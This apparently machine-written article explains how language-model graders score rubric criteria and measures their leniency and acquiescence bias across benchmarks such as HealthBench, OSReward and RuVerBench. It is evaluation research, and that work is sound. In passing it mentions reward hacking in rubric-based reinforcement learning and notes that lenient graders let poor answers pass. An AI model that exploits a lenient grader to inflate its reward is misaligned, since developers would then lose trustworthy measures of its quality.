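# Leniency and Acquiescence Bias in Yes/No Grading by Language Models

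## How a grader model turns yes/no verdicts into a score

Developers of language models often use one model to grade what another has written. The grading model, or *grader* (also called a judge or verifier), reads a response together with a short statement such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" and answers yes or no. The statement is a *criterion*, and the list of criteria for a prompt is a *rubric*. The method suits tasks such as medical advice, where a program can't check a response against a single correct answer but experts can write down what a good response should contain.

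Many graders mark unmet criteria as met far more often than they mark met criteria as unmet, though some err the other way. Two tendencies can cause the first kind of error. *Leniency* is a tendency to err in the response's favour. *Acquiescence*, a term from survey research, is a tendency to answer "yes" however the question is worded. They are easy to confuse because a typical criterion describes something good, so "yes" is also the favourable answer.

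### From a response to a number

Many later projects have copied the scoring rule from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol in full. 262 physicians wrote the benchmark's 48,562 criteria, each of which has a weight between −10 and +10. Those with positive weights, called *positive criteria*, describe something wanted, and those with negative weights, called *penalty criteria*, describe faults.

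The grader sees the conversation and, in the basic set-up, one criterion. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) includes the grader's instructions, which require it to return a short explanation and a true/false field named "criteria_met". If a criterion has several parts, the response being graded must satisfy all of them, but it need not cover every example listed after words like "such as".

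In one cost estimate, a HealthBench rubric averaged 11.6 criteria, so grading one response with a separate call for each criterion took an average of 11.6 calls. Putting up to three criteria in each call cut that to 4.3. The grading software in *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) still gives every criterion its own call, because a grader that judges several qualities together tends to let its judgment of one influence its judgment of the others. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models grade long records of coding sessions, and every model they tested graded less accurately once a call held four or five criteria.

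Once the verdicts are in, the score is simple arithmetic. Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and let $z_j$ be 1 if the grader calls the criterion met and 0 if not. Then

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

In words: add up the weights of all the criteria judged met, penalties included, and divide by the total positive weight.

Take an invented case. Someone has taken ibuprofen daily for two weeks, now has stomach pain, and asks whether to carry on. The response tells them to stop, explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, and suggests naproxen instead, which belongs to the same class of drugs and carries a similar risk. A grader that makes no mistakes would return these verdicts:

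| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen | +10 | yes | +10 |
| Lists signs of stomach bleeding that need urgent care | +7 | no | 0 |
| Asks which other medicines the user takes | +5 | no | 0 |
| Explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining | +3 | yes | +3 |
| Recommends another drug of the same class | −8 | yes | −8 |

The points sum to 5 and the positive weights sum to 25, so the score is 0.20. Without the naproxen suggestion, it would be 0.52. A single wrong "yes" on the signs of bleeding would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.48.

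The sum does not show which criteria a response met. A response that met only the first criterion would score 0.40, and so would one that met only the second and fourth. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to assigning fixed points to criteria partly for this reason. Even so, *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes the plain or weighted sum as the default. Some projects replace each verdict with the grader's probability that the criterion holds, but the same paper notes that confident judgments push this probability close to 0 or 1, so the result is close to the yes/no score.

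This rule leaves penalty weights out of the denominator, so a response can score below zero. One that recommended naproxen and met no positive criterion would get −0.32. Projects that use the rule handle negative scores differently, which matters when comparing their results. Shi and colleagues keep them and clip only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. *InclusionMed* (2026) does the same when it runs the related HealthBench Professional. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips each response's score separately. For two responses at −0.32 and 0.52, clipping only the average gives 0.10, while clipping each score gives 0.26.

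PRBench, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, has a version of the score that is never negative. It credits a response for each fault avoided and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula. Under this formula, the ibuprofen response would earn 13 points out of 33, or 0.39. An empty response would earn 8 out of 33, or 0.24, because it commits no fault, but it would score 0 under the HealthBench rule.

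### Where the scores go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of yes/no grading. *NPCBench* (2026), which covers a cancer of the nose and throat, compares 30 models by having one grader check each model's 103 consultation responses against 1,726 criteria. The resulting ranking is based on about 50,000 yes/no verdicts, and it can be produced without a person checking any of them.

Developers also use rubric scores to choose training data. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had several models answer each query, scored the answers, and kept the best one if it cleared a threshold. They dropped the query if no answer did. A grader that accepts too much weakens this filter because it lets poor answers clear the threshold.

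Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase the score. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early description of this approach, in which a grader checks each criterion and the normalised weighted sum is the reward. Plesner and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt and rewarded each according to how its score compared with those of the other seven. One of their 100-step runs involves about 96,000 responses with eleven or twelve criteria each, which requires more than a million verdicts, far too many for people to check.

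### Counting a grader's mistakes

The score doesn't show whether the verdicts behind it were right, so researchers compare those verdicts with *reference labels*, which are verdicts they treat as correct. Peng and colleagues had two groups of people independently label all 2,458 items in their benchmark, RuVerBench. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the items, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence. Plesner and colleagues instead used three leading models as references, and all three agreed on 81.5% of a sample of 454 criteria. Reference labels are therefore judgments too, and some apparent grader error may be error in the label.

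Each verdict falls into one of four cells:

| | Reference label: met | Reference label: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader: met** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Grader: not met** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

A *false positive* is an unmet criterion that the grader calls met. A *false negative* is a met criterion that it calls unmet. The counts yield these measures:

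- The *true positive rate*, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of met criteria that the grader also calls met.
- The *true negative rate*, TNR = TN / (TN + FP), is the share of unmet criteria that it also calls unmet. The false positive rate is 1 − TNR.
- The *met-rate*, (TP + FP) / all criteria, is how often the grader says "met", rightly or wrongly.
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of TPR and TNR.
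- *Discrimination*, or Youden's J, is TPR + TNR − 1. It carries the same information as balanced accuracy on a different scale: J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus 1.

J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts don't depend on the response. A grader that returns "met" at random 70% of the time will mark about 70% of both met and unmet criteria as met, so TPR is 0.7, TNR is 0.3, and J is zero. J is also zero for a grader that always returns "met".

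Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, gives such graders far too much credit when most criteria are met. Take 100 invented criteria, of which 80 are met and 20 are not:

| Grader | Met criteria accepted (of 80) | Unmet criteria rejected (of 20) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | J | Met-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 76 | 8 | 84% | 67.5% | 0.35 | 88% |
| Even-handed | 64 | 17 | 81% | 82.5% | 0.65 | 67% |
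| Always "met" | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

The lenient grader has the highest accuracy, even though it marks 12 of the 20 unmet criteria as met. The grader that reads nothing comes within a percentage point of the even-handed one. If the first two graders keep the same TPR and TNR but the mix is swapped, so that 20 criteria are met and 80 are not, the lenient grader's accuracy drops to 51% and the even-handed grader's rises to 84%, while balanced accuracy and J stay the same for both.

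F1, another popular measure, does no better. Its formula, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), has no term for true negatives, so it gives no credit for correct rejections. On the original mix, F1 is 0.90 for the lenient grader, 0.89 for the one that always returns "met" and 0.87 for the even-handed one.

Real data can be just as lopsided. The coding half of RuVerBench has 698 met criteria and 145 unmet ones, so a grader that always said "met" would reach 83% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. Peng and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason.

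The distortion can run the other way when the grader is looking for something rare. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two graders that searched for rule violations in a set where 8.3% of the items contained one. The first caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other items, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second grader had higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, despite missing more violations, because most items had none. The first had higher balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%. In 75% of 100,000 simulated choices among three graders, the one with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ranked the models under test. The figure was 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

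Balanced accuracy also has a serious limitation for studying leniency, because it does not show whether a grader is too lenient or too strict. A grader with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.40 gets the same J as one with a TPR of 0.40 and a TNR of 0.95, although the first accepts too much and the second rejects too much. Only the separate rates show this difference. The met-rate helps if the true share of met criteria is known, but wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. The three reference models of Plesner and colleagues had similar met-rates, between 38.5% and 41.2%, but failed to agree on nearly a fifth of the criteria.

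### Leniency and acquiescence

TPR and TNR describe whether a grader said "yes" or "no", but which verdict favours the response depends on the criterion. "Yes" is the favourable verdict for "lists signs of stomach bleeding", where it adds 7 points, but not for "recommends another drug of the same class", where it subtracts 8 points and "no" is favourable.

| | Positive criterion | Penalty criterion |
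|---|---|---|
| Leniency pushes the verdict towards | yes | no |
| Acquiescence pushes the verdict towards | yes | yes |

On positive criteria, a low true-negative rate (TNR) could come from either leniency or acquiescence. On penalty criteria, a lenient grader misses real faults (false negatives), while an acquiescent grader reports faults that aren't there (false positives). If a study pools both kinds of criteria in one table, its false positives combine mistakes that raise the score with mistakes that lower it.

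Penalty criteria are also awkward to judge, because the grader has to answer "true" for a bad response. The HealthBench-style prompt in Plesner and colleagues' paper tells the grader to report "whether the criterion is met, and not whether the response is good". The version for grading several criteria at a time adds an example in which a response gives dangerous advice and the penalty criterion reads "fails to give the user accurate information". The correct verdict is "true", because the response did fail to do this. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains over several paragraphs that a penalty criterion may mention what a good response would have done, but the grader must still judge only whether the fault is present.

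Some rubric writers avoid the problem by rewording each fault as something the response should not do. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, takes this approach, and a verdict of 1 means that the response avoided the pitfall. "Recommends another drug of the same class" would become "avoids recommending another drug of the same class". This removes the awkward question for the grader, but it makes "yes" the favourable answer to every criterion, so nobody can tell from the verdicts alone whether a grader that says "yes" too often is being generous or merely agreeable.

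## What tests of grader models have found

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) made an early measurement of leniency using trivia questions, which left almost no room for opinion. Nine models answered 400 questions, and thirteen graders marked every answer "correct" or "incorrect". Eleven graders were language models and two were simple text-matching rules. Each grader was given a list of acceptable answers, so it only had to compare. People find this task easy. When three people marked a sample of 1,200 answers, they agreed with the majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average.

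Most of the models did worse. From the best grader to the worst, the number of right answers accepted stayed about the same, but the number of wrong answers rejected fell quickly. Llama 2 70B even accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". When Thakur and colleagues estimated how each model graded answers it couldn't judge properly, they found that most heavily favoured "correct".

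The strong graders had a narrower problem with vague answers. The researchers sorted 900 answers from one model by kind of mistake. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. For a question about the five Tudor monarchs, a vague answer might list "Edward" and "Mary" without saying which Edward or which Mary.

The graders that agreed best with people made more false negatives than false positives. This doesn't necessarily mean they were strict, because error counts, unlike error rates, depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. Suppose a grader sees 300 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and it rejects 5% of the right ones and accepts 10% of the wrong ones. It makes 15 false negatives and 10 false positives, which looks strict, even though its error rate is twice as high on wrong answers, which looks lenient.

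### Feedback on student programs

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found a much larger asymmetry on a harder task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on each of 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then graded all the feedback, marking each comment valid or invalid. A comment was invalid if it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Human experts labelled the nearly 6,000 comments from six of the models and found only 453, about 7.5%, invalid.

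Most graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A grader with exactly those two rates would have an accuracy of about 91% on this mix of comments, slightly below the 92% it would get by approving every comment. Its discrimination (J) would be 0.21.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate (TNR) of the 14 graders, 53.5%, and the lowest true positive rate (TPR), 83.8%. Its J of 0.37 is well above the typical grader's, so it was better at telling good comments from bad. But because so few comments are bad, its wrong rejections would outnumber its wrong acceptances by about four to one, and its accuracy would be only about 81%.

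The choice of grader changed the tested models' results. Human experts found 92.8% of the comments by Qwen Coder Plus valid, while the graders' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The graders' estimates were too high on average, but the largest error in the study was the 75.2% estimate, which was 17.6 percentage points too low.

Jain and colleagues call the asymmetry "agreeableness". Because "valid" was always the favourable verdict, the asymmetry could reflect either leniency or acquiescence. The study also covers only one task, which is difficult because a grader has to work out what the student meant the program to do, then check the diagnosis and the suggested fix. The researchers leave open whether the same rates would appear elsewhere.

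### Medical criteria and physicians' labels

In June 2026 a comparison on medical rubrics gave a more mixed picture. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, needed a grader to evaluate a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, and tested five candidates on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts that physicians had labelled. J has been worked out here from the two rates:

| Grader | Accuracy | TPR | TNR | J |
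|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 0.41 |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 0.48 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 0.52 |
| gpt-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 0.50 |
| gpt-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 0.52 |

These figures cover only the criteria on which the physicians agreed. The first row shows this, because always answering "met" is right 85.2% of the time. That means 85.2% of the criteria behind these figures are met, whereas the physicians' met-rate for the whole set was 77%. Averaging TPR and TNR with weights of 85.2% and 14.8% reproduces the accuracy column, so all three columns must come from the same data. The excluded cases, on which the physicians disagreed, are probably the hardest.

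The graders differ far more in how strict they are than in how well they separate met from unmet criteria. TNR ranges from 44.6% to 81.9%, but J only from 0.41 to 0.52. gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5 have the same J, yet gpt-5 wrongly rejects nearly twice the share of met criteria.

Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians' share, at 3.8 points lower. The model is lenient when judged by error rates, since it wrongly accepts 32% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 16% of met ones. But met criteria are so common that it is strict by number of errors, with about 14 wrong rejections and 5 wrong acceptances for every 100 criteria in the table's mix.

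gpt-5 is strict by both measures. It wrongly rejects 30% of met criteria, wrongly accepts 18% of unmet ones, and has a met-rate nearly 19 points below the physicians'. Llama-4 Maverick is lenient by both. Ren observes that the stronger closed models marked too few criteria as met and the largest open ones too many, though five models are too few to establish a rule.

### Long records of agents' work

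Graders also check the work of agents, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. In RuVerBench, published the same month as Ren's comparison, Peng and colleagues tested 18 graders against 2,458 human-labelled verdicts. The verdicts cover research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens (word fragments), and coding sessions, which average about 49,000. In the research reports, 61% of the criteria are unmet, compared with 17% in the coding sessions.

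The best models were about as reliable as the human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7% balanced accuracy on the research reports and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding sessions, while the two groups of annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 51.6% on the research reports, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The only evidence on the direction of the errors is the researchers' own reading of the mistakes that three leading models made:

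| Grader | Coding sessions | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Strict: treated optional steps as required | Permissive: accepted partial reasoning and near-matches |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Permissive: sometimes overlooked missing steps | Strict about facts and formatting |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Permissive: sometimes overlooked missing steps | Permissive: accepted partial reasoning and near-matches |

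Two of the three models switched direction between domains. GPT-5.4 was more permissive on the research reports than on the coding tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter. The instructions may have contributed, because each domain had its own prompt. Under the research prompt, the grader had to accept a criterion that the report "adequately expresses", while under the coding prompt it had to judge whether the agent "clearly followed" a requirement. But every model got the same pair of prompts, so wording alone can't explain why the two models moved in opposite directions. The three models also tended to fail on different items, and their sets of errors overlapped by an average of only 16% in research and 21% in coding.

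The profiles describe the models but don't give error rates for each one, so readers can't tell from them how large the switch was. GPT-5.4 was the best grader in coding even though it was strict there.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, report both error rates. They tested 27 graders on 1,019 recorded runs of agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. Each grader judged the whole run a success or a failure instead of checking a list of criteria. It read the agent's written reasoning and actions along with the last five screenshots. Three people independently labelled every run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures.

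Most of the graders were lenient. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 99.8% of the successful runs but caught only 46.3% of the failed ones, and GPT-4o accepted 96.8% and caught 69.0%. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all graders, and about two to one among the strongest.

Part of that imbalance arises because the data contain more failures than successes, which gives graders more chances to accept wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate grader, wrongly accepted 11.1% of failures and wrongly rejected 8.9% of successes. These rates are close, but they correspond to about 64 wrong acceptances and 39 wrong rejections. The weaker graders' leniency is much too large to be explained by the greater number of failures.

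A few graders were too strict instead. Sun and colleagues place GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku in a small strict cluster. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 87.2% of failures but accepted 80.9% of successes, and the strictest grader in their results caught 92.2% and accepted 73.0%. They also state that at least 48% of every grader's mistakes were acceptances of unfinished tasks. That can't be right for the strictest grader, whose rates imply about 119 wrong rejections and 45 wrong acceptances.

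### Models released since summer 2026

Tests of newer models show errors in both directions, sometimes from the same model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three of the faster, cheaper models in September on two sets of yes/no criteria. One set has 819 verdicts on students' chemistry answers, with labels from teaching assistants. The other has 406 HealthBench verdicts, with labels from the majority of two to five physicians. Every criterion was positive, so a wrong "met" always favoured the response. Converted from their error rates, the results are:

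| Grader | Chemistry TPR | Chemistry TNR | HealthBench TPR | HealthBench TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.2% | 69.9% | 59.6% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 78.9% | 81.2% | 77.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.8% | 69.6% | 76.6% | 76.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna was lenient on chemistry and very strict on HealthBench, where it rejected two in five of the criteria that physicians considered met. Gemini 3.8 Flash was slightly strict on chemistry and close to balanced on HealthBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was lenient on chemistry and balanced on HealthBench. All three models used the same standard instructions on both sets, so a change of prompt can't explain the differences between sets, though it was a possible explanation for the RuVerBench results.

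The same study tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted answers and write no explanation. Both were lenient on both sets. On chemistry, when asked a plain yes/no question, Jev wrongly accepted 34.9% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 9.7% of met ones.

The three language models were mostly harsher than people on graded scales. Rao and Callison-Burch also used seven sets of human ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts, on scales of three to five levels. On average, all three models gave lower ratings than people did on six of the seven sets. The gap was widest for essays by learners of English, at between half a level and one level on a five-level scale. This may be partly because the human raters had their own instructions, which the models were not given, and because the models were prompted to choose the lower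 level when a text contradicted itself and neither reading was dominant.

Larger models from the same period can also be strict, and a model can be strict about one quality but lenient about another within the same document. *MARQ* (2026) tests how well models review engineering requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. Without extra guidance, Claude Opus 5 often called complete requirements incomplete, with a median false-alarm rate of 73%, but it rarely called correct requirements incorrect, with a median rate of zero. When the MARQ software supplied knowledge from systems engineering, the false-alarm rate for incompleteness fell to 9%, but the rate for incorrectness rose to 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol raised many false alarms with or without the software.

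Claude Opus 5 showed no such bias on a different task. *CheckerBench* (2026) evaluates agents that write programs for finding bugs in code, and uses Claude Opus 5 to judge their work. The researchers compared 600 of its yes/no judgments with the majority vote of three people. The model agreed with the majority 556 times, wrongly said "yes" 23 times and wrongly said "no" 21 times. Because the judgments covered several questions, the similar error counts are evidence that the model had no general bias towards either answer, but they don't show whether it was generous or harsh to the agents.

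Some language models still grade leniently. In *CalibratedRubric* (July 2026), language models gave positive verdicts to between 55.6% and 62.9% of the items in a dataset, while the human labels were positive for 47.1%.

### Why the results differ

Difficulty has a large effect, and OSReward allows a direct comparison because it has a subset of 284 hard runs. The human annotators had disagreed on most of these runs, and 70% of the subset are failures.

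| Grader | Successes accepted, all runs | Successes accepted, hard runs | Failures caught, all runs | Failures caught, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 46.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 45.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 69.8% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 43.0% | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 47.7% | 87.2% | 64.6% |

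On the hard runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted nearly all successes but missed more than half of the failures. GPT-5, which had been balanced on the full set, rejected more than half of the successes. Hard cases seem to push graders toward a default answer, which differs between models and isn't always to accept. The hard subset exaggerates how often graders miss failures, because Sun and colleagues deliberately included many failed runs whose records look like those of finished tasks.

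A grader model's poor results can be due partly to the evidence it was given, not only to its judgment. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 2,464 human verdicts on investment-banking work, much of it in spreadsheets and slide decks. They built a grading program, Gandalf, that lets the model open the files, run code and consult notes on the conventions of the field. They measured F1 on the unmet criteria, so a grader that always says "met" scores zero. With GPT-5.4 models as graders, Gandalf's F1 was more than 0.12 above that of rival programs, which gave the model less access or a more fixed procedure.

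The share of unmet criteria most affects studies that report counts or met-rates. On HealthBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash made 42 wrong acceptances and 41 wrong rejections in a sample where 54% of the criteria were met. If it had the same error rates on the mix in Ren's table, where 85% were met, it would make about 16 wrong rejections for every 3 wrong acceptances and look very strict.

The mix of good and bad work may also affect the rates. When nearly all of the work is good, as in Jain and colleagues' study, the few faults are probably subtler than those in poor work, and a grader will miss more of them. This is a guess, because none of these studies varies the mix while holding constant how hard the faults are to spot.

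Whether a grader counts as too lenient also depends on the reference labels. Sun and colleagues told annotators to fail any run in which the agent hadn't obtained or checked its answer in the software, even if the answer was correct. Peng and colleagues required positive evidence that a criterion was met and didn't accept partial fulfilment. But Jain and colleagues' experts counted a comment as valid even if it only explained the code and added nothing useful. A grader with one fixed standard would look more lenient against the first two sets of labels than against the third.

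A grader can also look lenient because the models that supplied the reference labels are strict. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, concludes that graders of rubrics "fail mostly by accepting". Its main example is a weak grader whose wrong acceptances outnumbered its wrong rejections, by 10.3% to 6.8% in medicine and by 19.8% to 4.4% in science. The reference labels came from a panel of leading models, some of which may be strict. In Ren's comparison, gpt-oss-120b marked slightly fewer criteria as met than the physicians did, but about 15 points more than gpt-5, so it would look far too lenient if gpt-5 supplied the labels. The review's conclusion fits the weak graders in most of these studies, but not gpt-5 or GPT-5.6 Luna on HealthBench.

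The remaining difference is model generation, which OSReward again lets us compare on identical runs. GPT-5 caught 87.9% of failures, up from 69.0% for GPT-4o, but accepted only 86.8% of successes, down from 96.8%. GPT-5.5 accepted 91.8% of successes while still catching 87.8% of failures. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of failures caught rose from 74.0% to 81.8%, while the share of successes accepted stayed between 95% and 96%. Newer models from both companies were better at rejecting bad work, so the very low true negative rates in Jain and colleagues' study, whose graders date from 2025 or earlier, are a poor guide to current models. A newer model may also reject too much good work, which has to be checked for each model and task.

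## How unequal error rates change a score, and how to correct it

Anyone who knows a grader's TPR and TNR can predict, on average, what score it will report. Suppose a system's responses truly meet a share θ of the criteria. The grader accepts a share TPR of the met criteria and wrongly accepts a share 1 − TNR of the unmet ones, so its met-rate will on average be

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})$$

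In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, graders typically had a TPR of about 0.96 and a TNR of about 0.25, and about 92.5% of the comments were valid. A grader with these rates would mark 94.4% of the comments valid, which is only 1.9 points too high. If half the comments were valid, it would mark 85.5% valid, 35.5 points too high. If none were valid, it would still mark 75% valid. A small error on mostly good work therefore doesn't show that a grader will score poor work fairly.

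### Shrunken differences and changed rankings

The equation rearranges to p = Jθ + (1 − TNR). If the grader has the same error rates on two systems, the second term cancels and the difference between their scores is J times the true difference. For this reason, Collot and colleagues describe a grader as a linear filter. With J at 0.21, systems with true rates of 50% and 60% get scores of 85.5% and 87.6%. Telling them apart takes about eleven times as many responses as it would with perfect labels.

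Shrinking keeps the systems in order if the grader's error rates are the same for all of them, but unequal error rates can reverse the order. Suppose one system truly meets 70% of the criteria and another 60%, and the grader has a TPR of 0.96 on both. The grader catches half of the first system's mistakes because they are obvious, but only a quarter of the second's because it writes more smoothly. The first system scores 82% and the second 88%.

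In Thakur and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B was one of the best graders of trivia answers, with a J of 0.88, and its scores for eight of the nine systems were within two points of the human scores. But it gave Llama 2 13B Chat 64.75%, while human graders gave it 56.5%, and this moved that system from eighth place to sixth. A text-matching rule, which accepted an answer only if it contained one of the listed answers word for word, scored every system between 10 and 22 points too low but swapped only one pair of neighbours in the ranking. A large error shared by all the systems changed the ranking less than a smaller error that fell mostly on one of them.

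### Separating skill from generosity

J shows how much of a true difference survives, but not whether scores come out too high or too low. Thakur and colleagues separate these with a simple model. The grader judges an answer properly with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores the answer's quality and says "correct" with probability $P_+$, which they call its leniency bias. This gives

$$\text{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+ \qquad \text{TNR} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+)$$

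Adding the two equations gives TPR + TNR = 1 + $P_c$, so $P_c$ is J under another name. The second equation also gives 1 − TNR = (1 − $P_c$)$P_+$, and therefore

$$P_+ = \frac{1-\text{TNR}}{2-\text{TPR}-\text{TNR}}$$

This is the rate of wrong acceptances divided by the sum of the two error rates. It is 0.5 for a grader that errs equally often in both directions and close to 1 for one that often accepts bad work but almost never rejects good work. Thakur and colleagues estimated it at 0.99 for Llama 2 70B, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo. Their estimate for JudgeLM 7B, a model trained specifically for grading, was only 0.19, so most of its leftover verdicts were rejections.

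The model is best read as a convenient restatement of two error rates, because any grader that beats chance fits it exactly. Thakur and colleagues support their estimates by showing that $P_c$ correlates at 0.98 with Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two measures of agreement would be expected to correlate, so this doesn't show that graders guess. GPT-4 Turbo's errors were not random, since it caught nearly all wrong names but only a third of vague answers.

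$P_+$ has a second, more useful meaning. Putting it into the first equation gives

$$p = J\theta + (1-J)P_+ \qquad\text{so}\qquad p-\theta = (1-J)(P_+-\theta)$$

The reported score is a weighted average of the true rate and $P_+$. It is too high when the true rate is below $P_+$, too low when the true rate is above it, and right on average when the two are equal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same crossover point. In its example, a grader with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 inflates the score when the true rate is below 75% and deflates it when the true rate is above 75%. For the grader with rates of 0.96 and 0.25, the crossover is at 94.9%. The inflation in that case was small because the true rate of 92.5% is just below the crossover.

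The physician-labelled verdicts in Ren's comparison show how far generosity can vary when skill doesn't:

| Grader | J | P₊ (crossover) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-253B | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| gpt-5 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

Despite their equal J, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5 would report very different scores for the same system:

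| True rate | Score from gpt-oss-120b | Score from gpt-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 48% | 34% |
| 50% | 58% | 44% |
| 77% | 72% | 58% |
| 90% | 79% | 65% |

The two graders' scores differ by 14 points in every row. Both graders shrink a true difference of 60 points, from 30% to 90%, to 31 points. Either grader can rank systems as long as its error rates are the same for every system, but its scores can't be compared with the other grader's.

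gpt-oss-120b reported too low a met-rate in Ren's data because the true rate there was above its crossover of 67%. On a system that met half its criteria, the same model would report too high a score.

Ren's figures allow a rough check of the formula. From the physicians' met-rate of 77%, the formula predicts met-rates 18.9 points lower for gpt-5 and 4.9 points lower for gpt-oss-120b. Ren observed gaps of nearly 19 and 3.8 points, respectively. The small mismatch for gpt-oss-120b is unsurprising, because the error rates come only from the criteria on which physicians agreed.

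### Weighted rubrics

A weighted rubric score follows the same arithmetic, one criterion at a time. Let $x_j$ be 1 if the response truly meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and let $W$ be the total positive weight. The expected score is

$$E[s] = \frac{1}{W}\Big[\sum_j w_j(1-\text{TNR}_j) + \sum_j w_j J_j x_j\Big]$$

The first sum is the same for every response. The second sum depends on the response's quality, and each criterion in it has an *effective weight* of $w_j J_j$ instead of $w_j$. The algebra is the same for negative weights. A criterion that the grader can't judge has an effective weight of zero, however many points the rubric gives it.

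The four positive criteria from the ibuprofen example show the effect. The error rates here are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | TPR | TNR | Effective weight | Expected points if unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen | 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 9.5 | 0.2 |
| Lists signs of stomach bleeding that need urgent care | 7 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 2.45 | 4.2 |
| Asks which other medicines the user takes | 5 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
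| Explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining | 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.75 |

The grader often accepts a vague warning as a list of bleeding signs, so a response with only a vague warning gets, on average, 4.2 of the 7 points for listing them. Listing the signs properly adds only 2.45 more. Asking about other medicines now counts for almost twice as much as listing the signs, although the physicians who write such rubrics might care more about the bleeding.

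This can reverse a ranking even when the grader treats every system alike. One response tells the user to stop and lists the bleeding signs. Its correct score is 17 points out of 25, or 0.68. Another tells the user to stop and asks about other medicines, and its correct score is 15 points, or 0.60. The grader's expected scores for the two are 0.70 and 0.78, respectively.

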